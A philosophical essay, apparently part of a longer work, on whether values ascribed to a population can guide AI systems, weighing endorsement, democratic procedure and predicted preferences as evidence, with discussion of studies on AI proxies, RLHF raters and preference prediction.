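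Doctors sometimes act on predictions of this kind, as when a patient is unconscious and they ask what she would have wanted. A population is a little like her because it can't answer as a group, but its members are awake and a planner can ask them. If a conscious patient refuses surgery, the surgeon can't override her refusal by predicting that she would consent if she understood the statistics better, but can explain them and ask again.

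### Endorsement in proposals for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. He argues that nobody can make AI ethical just by training it on people's existing choices, and he thinks revealed preferences have no clear authority over what AI systems should do. He cites Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. That is a problem for endorsement too, because someone who has adapted to deprivation may sincerely approve of her own modest wants.

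Gabriel argues that better information may not solve such problems, since well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others. He therefore looks for principles that people with different outlooks could each accept for their own reasons. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Human rights are Gabriel's leading candidate. Some people support them because they consider life sacred, and others because rights have tended to promote welfare. He also considers principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and principles they approve by vote.

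Gabriel is cautious about claims of an existing consensus on AI. A survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but the guidelines differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel adds a condition that other accounts of ideal endorsement lack: people should continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Researchers can check this, unlike a forecast of what fully informed people would endorse, although people may keep endorsing principles only because they are used to them.

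In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to build the distinction between wanting and valuing into the data that AI systems use. They point out that a person who puts her career before her relationships leaves the same record of choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate values from tastes, fads and addictions by setting conditions on what counts as a value. One possible condition is that a value must matter to someone as part of living well and not only as a means, which would exclude acquiring wealth. Another is that a change of values counts as progress only if the new value improves on the old one in the person's own judgment, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see that both matter as forms of respect, and that respect also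 explains when each should give way to the other.

One method that Edelman and colleagues describe uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, instead of recording answers like "pro-life" or "follow Biblical teachings". This can uncover agreement between people whose slogans differ. But believers who say that the girl should follow the Bible may be stating the value they endorse most deeply. If so, treating their answer as an ideological slogan puts the designers' idea of a value ahead of the believers' endorsement. Edelman and colleagues say that they want to constrain the form of values but not their content, which is hard to do in this case. They acknowledge that thick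 models are still mostly theoretical.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that AI systems should follow the values people aspire to, not those their behaviour reveals. Users say they want accurate and honest answers, for example, but tend to reward flattering ones when rating replies. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train AI to be competent within strict limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements over matters such as growth and conservation.

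Kazeev and Phan's examples don't all fit the contrast between aspirations and flaws. By one estimate they cite, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. These adults say they believe this, so they aren't acting against their principles, and some of them would no doubt say the same after careful thought. To exclude this view, Kazeev and Phan need a standard other than endorsement.

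In their discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, and that developers can test AI systems for these qualities without asking what anyone prefers. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it doesn't rest on anybody's approval. A doctor's AI assistant might get more patients to finish a course of treatment by exaggerating how well the treatment works. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the exaggeration even if a fully informed humanity would endorse it.

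## The case that authority comes from a legitimate procedure

Suppose that all 1,000 commuters endorse honesty, competence and safe streets, and would still do so after any amount of reflection. The planner still has to decide whether to close the road past the primary school to cars. Some residents think safety requires it. Others expect the closure to push traffic onto a street with a blind bend, where more children would get hurt. Both groups value safety but disagree about how to achieve it, so asking them about the value again would not help the planner decide.

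The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) starts from the difficulty that large groups need coordinated responses to their problems but disagree about both the problems and the solutions. Coordination is therefore hard unless somebody has the right to issue directives. Democratic theorists trace that right to a legitimate procedure, such as a fair vote.

### Raz's account of authority

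The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of authority pays little attention to procedures. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer depends on the difference between a request and an order. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates the difference with a mother who tells her son to wash the dishes. If she had asked him as a favour, he could have weighed her request against the tennis match he had planned, but she intends her order to replace such considerations. On Raz's account, a legitimate directive is a content-independent reason to act and a reason not to act on some of the considerations it replaces.

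Raz's main test for legitimacy is the normal justification thesis. A person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directives than by deciding for himself. A patient who knows no medicine has reason to take whatever drug will cure him, and he is more likely to take it if he does what his doctor says. The doctor might even have authority over a patient who knows slightly more medicine than she does, if being ill clouds his judgement. Raz adds that authorities should base their directives on reasons their subjects already have, so that authority serves them.

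An authority can help people act on their reasons without having expertise, for instance by choosing a side of the road and making everyone drive on it. The commuting town is a harder case. If a council ordered everyone to take the bus and everyone else obeyed, a commuter would still get to work sooner by disobeying. The order helps her act on her reasons only if they include a reason not to slow her neighbours down.

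Under Raz's test, the town's habit of driving has no authority, because residents don't tell anyone what to do merely by driving. An AI planner might have some authority. If residents would get a safer road plan by following the planner than by arguing among themselves, then under the test they should follow it, even if nobody has asked them what they think.

Hershovitz objects that people care how governments reach decisions. A patient doesn't mind whether her doctor read the research or rang a specialist, provided the treatment is right, but citizens mind when a government decides important matters behind closed doors, even if it decides them well. Raz accepts that authority can arise in ways the normal justification thesis doesn't describe, but Hershovitz argues that in a democracy the thesis doesn't describe even the normal way. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also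 argues that Raz's account cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from.

### Fair procedures among equals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as collective decision-making in which the participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. One argument that this equality creates authority starts from the shortage of moral experts. Hershovitz points out that experts are harder to identify in morality and politics than in medicine. If nobody has a better claim than anyone else to settle a question that affects them all, people who respect one another as equals should settle it as equals. Marmor's *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly treats fairness as part of what makes an authority legitimate, and argues that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power.

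Suppose the residents vote by 550 to 450 to close the school road. The 450 may still be right about the blind bend. But if one of them removes the barriers, she gives her own judgement more weight than her neighbours'. She has a reason to accept the result because she had the same say as everybody else, and the winners would have had the same reason if they had lost. A procedure can also produce an answer when people's endorsements are inconsistent. A council that votes only on complete plans, and has a rule for breaking ties, can tell Ana, Ben and Chloe whether they are getting a cycle lane.

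Hershovitz leaves open how far the losers must go along with the result. A minority that loses every vote has less reason to believe that the procedure treats its members as equals, and a majority can't make persecution acceptable by voting for it. Someone can also think democracy is the best system of government without thinking that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff calls laws that do not morally bind the people they address "authority gaps". If a law's democratic origin sometimes creates a duty to obey it, democracies may have fewer of these gaps, but they will probably still have some.

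### A perfectly predicted referendum

Consent would give the losers a more direct reason to accept a decision, but few citizens have ever consented to their government. John Locke held that people can consent tacitly. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship against his will doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Silence also means little when the person asking for consent has no standing to ask. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a board meeting and proposes a date for the next one. If the directors say nothing, they haven't agreed to the date. A company is in much the same position if it announces what its AI system will do on humanity's behalf and treats the lack of objections as approval.

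Consent that people would have given, but did not, is weaker still. Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) criticises John Rawls's idea that principles of justice are those people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or tastes. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but this only draws attention to how sensible the rule is and does not commit him to it. Similarly, a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, need not sell it at that price on Wednesday.

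Suppose an AI system can predict exactly how every resident would vote if the town held a referendum today on closing the school road. It forecasts 550 votes for closure and 450 against. The poker game suggests that the forecast may be evidence of good reasons to close the road without being an additional reason to close it.

But Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one even if he later objects. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have agreed then, in those circumstances. The forecast also predicts how the residents would decide now, in their actual circumstances, so they too may seem to lose nothing by not being asked.

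But the residents are awake, so the planner can ask them. The cases also differ because the patient would have consented to his own treatment, while 450 residents would have voted against the closure. After a real vote, those residents have a reason to accept the closure because they took part as equals. They don't take part in a forecast, even if it gives every predicted ballot the same weight, as a defender could reply. A parent can likewise give each child's wishes the same weight without letting the children decide. In a referendum the residents control the result, and the planner is bound by it even if it surprises the forecasters. With a forecast, the planner chooses the question, when to ask it and whether to be bound by the answer.

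In an emergency the forecast might be enough. If the road began to collapse at night and nobody could reach the residents, the planner could reasonably close it until morning based on their predicted answer.

### What human raters contribute

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a similar distinction between evidence and authority in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use paid raters' rankings to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Coyne asks why developers should take the raters' judgements into account, and describes three possible roles for those judgements.

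In the first, which he calls extension, the raters apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers may overrule any rater who gets those views wrong. In the second, the raters supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority, which means their judgements give the developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developers still disagree.

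A lone rater has no authority of this kind. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could acquire it under two conditions. They must be a random or representative selection of the general population, and the developers must consent to their having it. The raters then form a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice. Each role calls for a different way of working:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
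|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the developers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative group, or people who know the community well | A random, representative group |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to check the answers | Against the developers' answers or one another's | Against one another's | Without expecting agreement | Without expecting agreement |
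| How to combine them | A single verdict is usually enough | A single verdict is usually enough | Keep the spread of opinion | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

When OpenAI recruited raters for its 2022 work on GPT-3, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if the raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgment. But a company that filtered its raters this way and then presented them as representatives of the public would mislead people. Coyne warns that such a company would appear to share responsibility for what its system does while keeping control of it.

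He recommends different processes for different kinds of question. Developers can treat raters' judgements as evidence about whether a drug dose is correct, and can usually follow their own taste on whether a chatbot should sound excited. He would give raters authority over politically divisive questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to discuss it.

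Coyne's second condition makes the raters' authority depend on the developers, who also choose the values and the method of counting. He compares the developers to a government that sets up an independent agency. But a legitimate government has authority over its citizens and can delegate it, while a developer has rights over its own product. The developer's consent may therefore explain why the raters' verdict binds the developer, but not why anyone else should accept it. Other people's reason to accept the verdict depends entirely on the raters being representative.

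### Proxies that vote for citizens

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask what a democracy would lose if language models took over parts of it. They list six democratic values, three of which matter in themselves: *equality* of standing among citizens, *authorisation* of those who act for them, and *participation* in political life. The other three matter for their effects. *Conciliation* means giving losers a clear reason to accept defeat and helping opponents compromise. *Transformation* means that people's views change as they deal with one another, and *collective intelligence* means that groups make better decisions by pooling what their members know.

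Lazar and Manuali consider an AI proxy that votes for a citizen by predicting what she would prefer. They doubt that current systems can do this reliably, but argue that even reliable proxies would fail on participation, because nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to software. They argue that proxies would also fail on transformation. A proxy extrapolates from views the citizen already holds, and although repeated surveys would let her update them, she would never have to face someone who disagrees with her. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that collective intelligence would suffer, because political argument brings out hidden information and politicians sometimes propose things that nobody could have worked out from existing preferences.

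Their argument about conciliation is weaker. They say that losers could hardly be expected to accept what the proxies decide, and cite their earlier criticism of language models that write consensus statements by a process nobody can inspect or reproduce. But a town could count its proxies' votes by ordinary majority rule, which anyone can check, although a loser still couldn't check whether her neighbour's proxy voted as the neighbour would have. Letting all residents see and correct their proxies' votes before the count would remove much of this worry, but it would be very like having them vote themselves.

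It also matters whether the citizen appointed the proxy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a scheme in which each person controls and personalises an agent that could vote on her behalf. Someone who appoints such an agent, and can dismiss it, has made an actual decision, so its votes may have an authority that a forecast of her votes lacks.

AI proxies for people who abstain have no such mandate. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) uses more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted. The paper treats a result as inaccurate if people abstained out of distrust or a lack of digital skills and their votes would have changed it. But it accepts that people may have legitimate reasons to abstain and can send a powerful message by doing so. If a town counted a persona's vote for someone who had abstained in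 protest, it would override her decision not to vote.

### Experts, voters and coercion

Developers could avoid these complications by asking experts in ethics to write the rules for AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what might justify involving the people affected instead. One possible justification is that people know best what is good for them. Anyone who relies on it would have to show that people do better when they have a say, and explain why voters sometimes seem to act against their own interests.

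Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. For example, if each of 1,001 residents has a 55% chance of picking the safer of two road plans, the majority will pick it about 99.9% of the time. But in practice voters influence one another, and the theorem would also support a vote by a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas democrats often appeal to uncertainty about whether there is one. And if the residents should accept the result only because it is probably right, the vote is evidence about road safety and has no authority.

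Steingrüber and Baum think that an argument from coercion is more promising. AI systems seldom give orders, but they can stop people from doing what they want, as when a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. To justify democratic control on this basis, its defenders need to establish four claims:

1. Developers can coerce people through the rules they give an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
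3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts have no other way of preventing illegitimate coercion.

These claims are all hard to establish. A user who can switch to another assistant, or do without one, isn't coerced, so experts could avoid coercion by ensuring that people can choose among differently aligned systems. Democratic procedures also rest on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some affected people may reject, and a vote can't justify these assumptions without relying on them. If the rules include only what everyone can accept, they may be too limited to regulate an AI system.

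Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and voters may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them with safeguards against AI monopolies. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can often use another, but the residents of a town have only one road network. Given Steingrüber and Baum's point about alternatives, the argument from coercion gives the residents a stronger claim to a vote on the road plan than it gives the users of a chatbot with many competitors.

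### Whether losers accept the result

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, one of which was to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of each group saw a chart of other participants' support for the proposal, predicted from their interviews, and could listen to recordings of those participants describing their experiences. At the end, everyone saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

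Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations), felt they understood it better (by 0.77) and were more willing to comply (by 0.34), though the last result was less certain (*p* = 0.06). People who had given an interview felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The chart had no meaningful effect on either group's support for the policies.

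The comparison between interviewed and other participants is the weaker part of the design, because the interviewed participants were returning for a second session and the others were new recruits. The outcome also had no consequences for any participant. In follow-up conversations, some participants refused to accept majority support as a reason. One complained that the explanation didn't mention whether the policy would be good for business.

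The study measured whether people *felt* the process was legitimate. The researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and selected the profiles on the chart so that average support matched it, so participants who came to trust the process were trusting a result that no vote had produced. This was a sensible way to study how people respond to losing a vote, but a planner could use a similar chart to get residents to accept a decision they had no part in.

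### Populations without a procedure

The town could hold a referendum, but humanity has no way of holding one, and neither do the users of a platform unless somebody organises it. If authority requires a legitimate procedure, humanity as a whole authorises nothing, so an AI company that promises to do what humanity wants has no mandate from it, however well the company predicts what people do. This is awkward for the democratic view, because people seem to have the strongest claim to a say in decisions that affect almost everyone, as some decisions about AI do.

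One reply is to let a representative random sample decide. Organisers could draw 1,000 people by lot from the whole world and give them time and information. Everyone would have the same chance of selection, roughly one in eight million. Coyne cites philosophers who would choose legislators by lot, and a representative group's authority is easier to accept than that of one randomly chosen person.

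But the sample's resemblance to the population mainly makes its verdict good evidence of what everyone would decide after the same preparation, which is hypothetical consent again. Jurors can bind other people partly because a legal system summons them and gives effect to their verdicts. If a company draws the sample, it has chosen the question and the voting rule without anybody's permission. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should decide democratically even how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a deliberative council, but somebody would still have to choose the council. The decision of a sample that the company couldn't overrule still wouldn't be humanity's, though it would probably be fairer than the present arrangement, in which a few people make most of the important design choices.

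A second reply relies on existing institutions. States, cities and trade unions have procedures for deciding on behalf of their members, and can use them to regulate AI. This works well for the town if it has an elected council, because the planner should then follow the council's decision and can stop asking what the town wants. Existing institutions represent humanity less evenly. Many people live under governments they can't vote out, and when states negotiate with one another, a government may have one vote whether it represents a billion people or ten thousand. The users of a global platform typically come from many states and have no institution of their own.

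The third reply is that AI systems should exercise restraint and leave contested questions alone until a procedure exists. This is most attractive when waiting would do little harm or when a mistake would be permanent. In the commuting town, waiting means keeping the present roads, which prolongs the traffic and favours anyone who prefers a town full of cars. Somebody also has to decide which questions are contested. Restraint therefore needs a justification, just as building does.

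These replies do not give humanity a will that an AI system could obey. The planner can still act for people's good, but it can't tell a resident who disagrees with its plan that humanity, or the town, has already settled the question.

### Foreigners and future people

Even a legitimate procedure seems to bind only those who had a part in it. Suppose that closing the school road sends lorries through the next village. The villagers had no vote, so having had an equal say can't be their reason to accept the lorries. This raises what democratic theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should belong to the group that decides. The town can't solve it by voting, because it would first have to settle who may vote. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, but who is affected depends partly on which plan wins.

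Outsiders may still have a duty not to interfere with the town's decisions, even if they have no duty to obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these two duties. A foreign government doesn't have to obey a legitimate state's laws, but it shouldn't obstruct them. The villagers could likewise have a reason to leave the town's barriers alone, out of respect for people who are governing themselves. That reason weakens as more of the burden falls on the village, and it gives the villagers no reason to stop complaining. If the two places keep affecting each other's roads, a joint council would have a better claim to decide for both.

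People who aren't born yet can't vote or object, but later residents of the town will inherit its procedure. If they can vote to reopen the school road, the earlier decision binds them only as long as they leave it in place. This defence fails when a decision takes the choice away from them, as when a town demolishes a medieval bridge or voters approve an AI system that nobody can later alter. Present voters sometimes have to make irreversible decisions anyway, since doing nothing can be irreversible too. Because they can't give future people an equal say in such a decision, they owe them one that serves their interests.

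## The case that predicted values are evidence and nothing more

On the most deflationary of the six answers, an ascribed value is only evidence about what the members of a population need, believe or would accept, and it carries no weight once better evidence is available. Ascribed values are still useful even if they bind nobody, because a planner that has a duty to decide in future residents' interests must find out what those interests are, and one of the few things it can observe is what present residents do. From "the town wants to drive", the planner can infer that people are in a hurry, that the bus is currently slower, and that a new car park would probably fill up.

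### A test for telling evidence from authority

A visitor who follows a crowd out of a station loses her reason to follow it once she sees the exit. Statisticians would say that seeing the exit *screens off* the crowd's movement. Let *H* be the claim that a plan would suit the commuters, *A* the value ascribed to them and *B* some better information. *B* screens off *A* if P(*H* | *A* and *B*) = P(*H* | *B*). To test whether the ascribed value has authority beyond its use as evidence, we can give the planner *B* and ask whether *A* still gives it any reason to act.

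A reason can also still matter after it is outweighed. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a child needs to go to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation, whereas someone who ignores a forecast of rain because the sky has cleared doesn't owe the forecaster anything.

At first, the planner has only the record of 1,000 daily car journeys, and planning for cars is a sensible guess. Then it learns that everybody would save 15 minutes if they all took buses, and that all 1,000 residents would vote for the buses. It still has some reasons for caution, since residents have spent money on their cars and would keep driving if the plan let them, so the planner needs a way to keep the roads clear. But these reasons concern what residents would lose and what the plan requires, and they would matter just as much if nobody had ever said that the town wants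 to drive.

Suppose two plans offer the same journey times at the same cost, residents would be equally happy with either, and only one keeps the cars. If the town's want had authority, it would break the tie. But it is hard to see what the planner would get wrong by tossing a coin. Someone who thinks the town has desires of its own may disagree, so the test can't refute that view. But they have to accept that the planner could let down the town by tossing a coin, even if no resident is let down.

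A real vote does better on the test. If the residents had seen the figures and voted 600 to 400 for cars, the planner would have a reason to plan for cars even if certain that buses would suit them better.

In real towns, unlike the invented one, new evidence rarely covers everything the old evidence did. Commuters care about more than time. If many of them drive only after dark, the journey record may reveal a fear of the bus stop that nobody mentioned in a survey about routes. A planner who learns how people would vote should therefore still check the journey record.

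### Predictions in policymaking

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) start from the problem that representatives often misjudge what their constituents want, while asking the public directly can be expensive. They distinguish several ways of using AI to predict public preferences. A government can use a prediction to inform whoever decides, or make it part of the decision procedure. The prediction can be about a group or an individual, and it can cover preferences, such as support for closing the school road, or the values behind them, such as concern for children's safety. A planner who knows about the concern for safety can look for a plan that also deals with the blind bend, but inferring values from behaviour leaves more room for error than predicting a yes or a no.

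Lim and Savulescu recommend that policymakers use predictions to screen policies for likely objections, to check their own beliefs about what people would accept, and to help justify proposals. The first two uses fit the evidence view well. If the software predicts that shopkeepers will object to losing their parking, the planner can talk to them. The third use is riskier. A prediction that most residents would probably accept a plan is a reason to expect it to work, but if the mayor offers that prediction to an opponent as a reason to comply, the mayor is using it in place of a vote.

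Others would make prediction part of the procedure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes an AI that learns a citizen's views and need not consult her on a ballot question if her past behaviour makes her position clear. But if she then disagreed, nobody would think the proxy's answer should count instead of hers. Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), accept that AI can help discover what a public might agree on but warn against letting it make binding decisions. They add that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so an AI that accurately predicts poll answers may not accurately predict how people would vote after a debate.

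In an earlier paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu and others give public preferences a larger role. They argue that widespread preferences should not prevail where different ethical theories agree against them, but should help determine policy where philosophers reasonably disagree. In the second case, the preferences are hard to treat as mere evidence, since a survey is unlikely to reveal the right answer to a question that divides philosophers. A better explanation is that people should have a say on such questions, and predicting their preferences doesn't give them one.

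Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, doubt that a prediction will remain a mere tool once officials have it. They discuss simulations in which language models play members of a population. Legislators and residents often can't scrutinise such a model, so it replaces their judgement instead of informing it. An imperfect result that enters the policy record can also become the baseline for later models.

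One proposal sets three preconditions for simulating populations. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Second, nobody should simulate a population without its participation, and its members should help choose the scenarios and have a formal chance to contest the results. Third, identifiable people must answer for each important choice, and someone other than the commissioning party must check the model.

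Luo and colleagues give two reasons for requiring participation, and neither implies that a simulation has authority. They say that residents notice errors that technical reviewers miss, and that a simulation of how immigrants respond to support services could help a hostile government plan deportations. These reasons are a reply to the objection that participation may seem excessive if a simulation is only evidence, since towns count cars without asking the drivers. Lim and Savulescu think policymakers can avoid or reduce the dangers by following their recommendations for using predictions, so they disagree with Luo and colleagues mainly about how officials will behave.

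A simulated referendum on transport shows how easily a prediction can look like a decision by residents, even when none of them voted. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models represent communities in Chicago and Houston and vote on 27 packages, each combining a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers. The results broadly matched what a conventional travel model recommended, although the simulated votes were less favourable to taxes. Some agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had given the language models the travel model's estimates to guide their votes.

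### How accurate the predictions are

The best evidence on predicting how groups respond comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects, such as the change in people's answers after reading a message. They used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and predicted each effect by comparing those answers across conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies made public after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

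GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at judging their size. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it estimated them at about twice their real size and was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. GPT-4 is also an old model, and further training helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on answers from past experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies aligned 36% more closely with the distribution of people's real answers.

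Predicting what a particular person thinks is harder. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 election. Language models trained on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people. They were also more accurate than assuming that everyone supports whatever their own side's candidate proposes.

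The group's overall ranking of the policies was easier to recover. The choices of a random 5% of participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267, and adding predicted choices raised this to about 75%.

Whether errors about individuals make a group prediction wrong depends on the direction of those errors. Suppose 550 residents of the town favour closing the school road and 450 oppose it. Software that is right about 70% of each side will predict 385 + 135 = 520 votes for closure, which is the correct outcome. Software that is right about 60% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents will predict only 330 + 90 = 420 votes for closure, which is the wrong outcome, although its overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 69%.

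The planner can correct for this by asking some of the residents. For experiments, van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend treating predictions as additional measurements alongside people's answers, and not as a replacement for them. One simple method of this kind, applied to a poll of the town, is:

estimated support = average prediction for everybody + average of (answer − prediction) among those asked

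Suppose the lopsided software predicts 42% support. The planner polls 100 residents at random and finds 57 in favour, where the software predicted 44. Adding the difference of 13 percentage points to the software's 42% gives an estimate of 55%, which is closer to the truth than the poll or the software alone. If the planner polls all 1,000 residents, the predictions cancel out and the estimate depends only on the residents' answers. On the evidence view, this is exactly how a planner should use predictions.

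Predicting an attitude, however accurately, doesn't show that anyone should act on it. A model that predicts how people respond to messages predicts a different public opinion for each message. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. If accurate prediction gave an attitude authority, whoever chose the message would also choose what the public had authorised.

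### Predicting votes and judging interests

A planner who treats attitudes as evidence has to decide whether to use them as evidence of how people would vote or of what would be good for them, since these can differ. Political theorists call a representative a delegate if she votes as her constituents would, and a trustee if she follows her own judgement about what is best. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters.

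As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's choice from a short biography. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes or a no would be for that voter in each of six five-year periods. The researchers weighted the six scores by 1, *α*, *α*² and so on, added them up, and counted a vote for the option with the higher total. Suppose closing the school road scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the others, while leaving it open always scores 50. If *α* is 0, only the first five years count and the trustee votes against closure. If *α* is 1, it votes for closure by 340 to 300. The vote switches when *α* is just above 0.5, so whoever sets *α* can settle the result. The researchers also used a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

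On 15 contested proposals, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the opinion the model gave when it was not answering for a voter. Agreement with that opinion rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On topics where experts largely agree, the votes moved towards the experts' view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The shifts were especially large for Republican and low-income voters.

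Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off here between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' own opinions matched the expert consensus on every topic that had one, so the experiment can't show whether a trustee weighs the evidence or votes by its own views. The experiment also had no real voters who could say whether the votes served their interests.

The evidence view faces a worry about paternalism, since a planner who feels sure of people's interests could overrule them. A defender can reply that only *predicted* attitudes are mere evidence. The planner may use them to draft a plan that residents are likely to accept, and should then let the residents decide.

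### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient cannot make decisions, her relatives usually have to choose what she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate this standard into a factual question, what she would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act accordingly. Software can help only with the factual question.

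Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives were wrong in around a third of hypothetical cases. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed software that would predict a patient's choice from surveys of people who are similar in traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that facts about similar people are not the patient's own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and interviews.

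Starke, Schopp and colleagues (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025) tested the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives or slightly more, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026).

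Earp and colleagues hope that models based on long interviews will do much better, and mention an accuracy of about 85%. But in the study they cite, the model predicted participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the model is right about 68% of the time. Testing is also difficult, because researchers have to ask healthy people about imagined illnesses, and patients who never recover can't confirm a prediction.

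Marco Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving a patient the right treatment is not the same as respecting her autonomy, an objection that applies even to a perfect predictor. He thinks predictors could still be worth having because using them honours the patient's identity or relieves her relatives of a burden.

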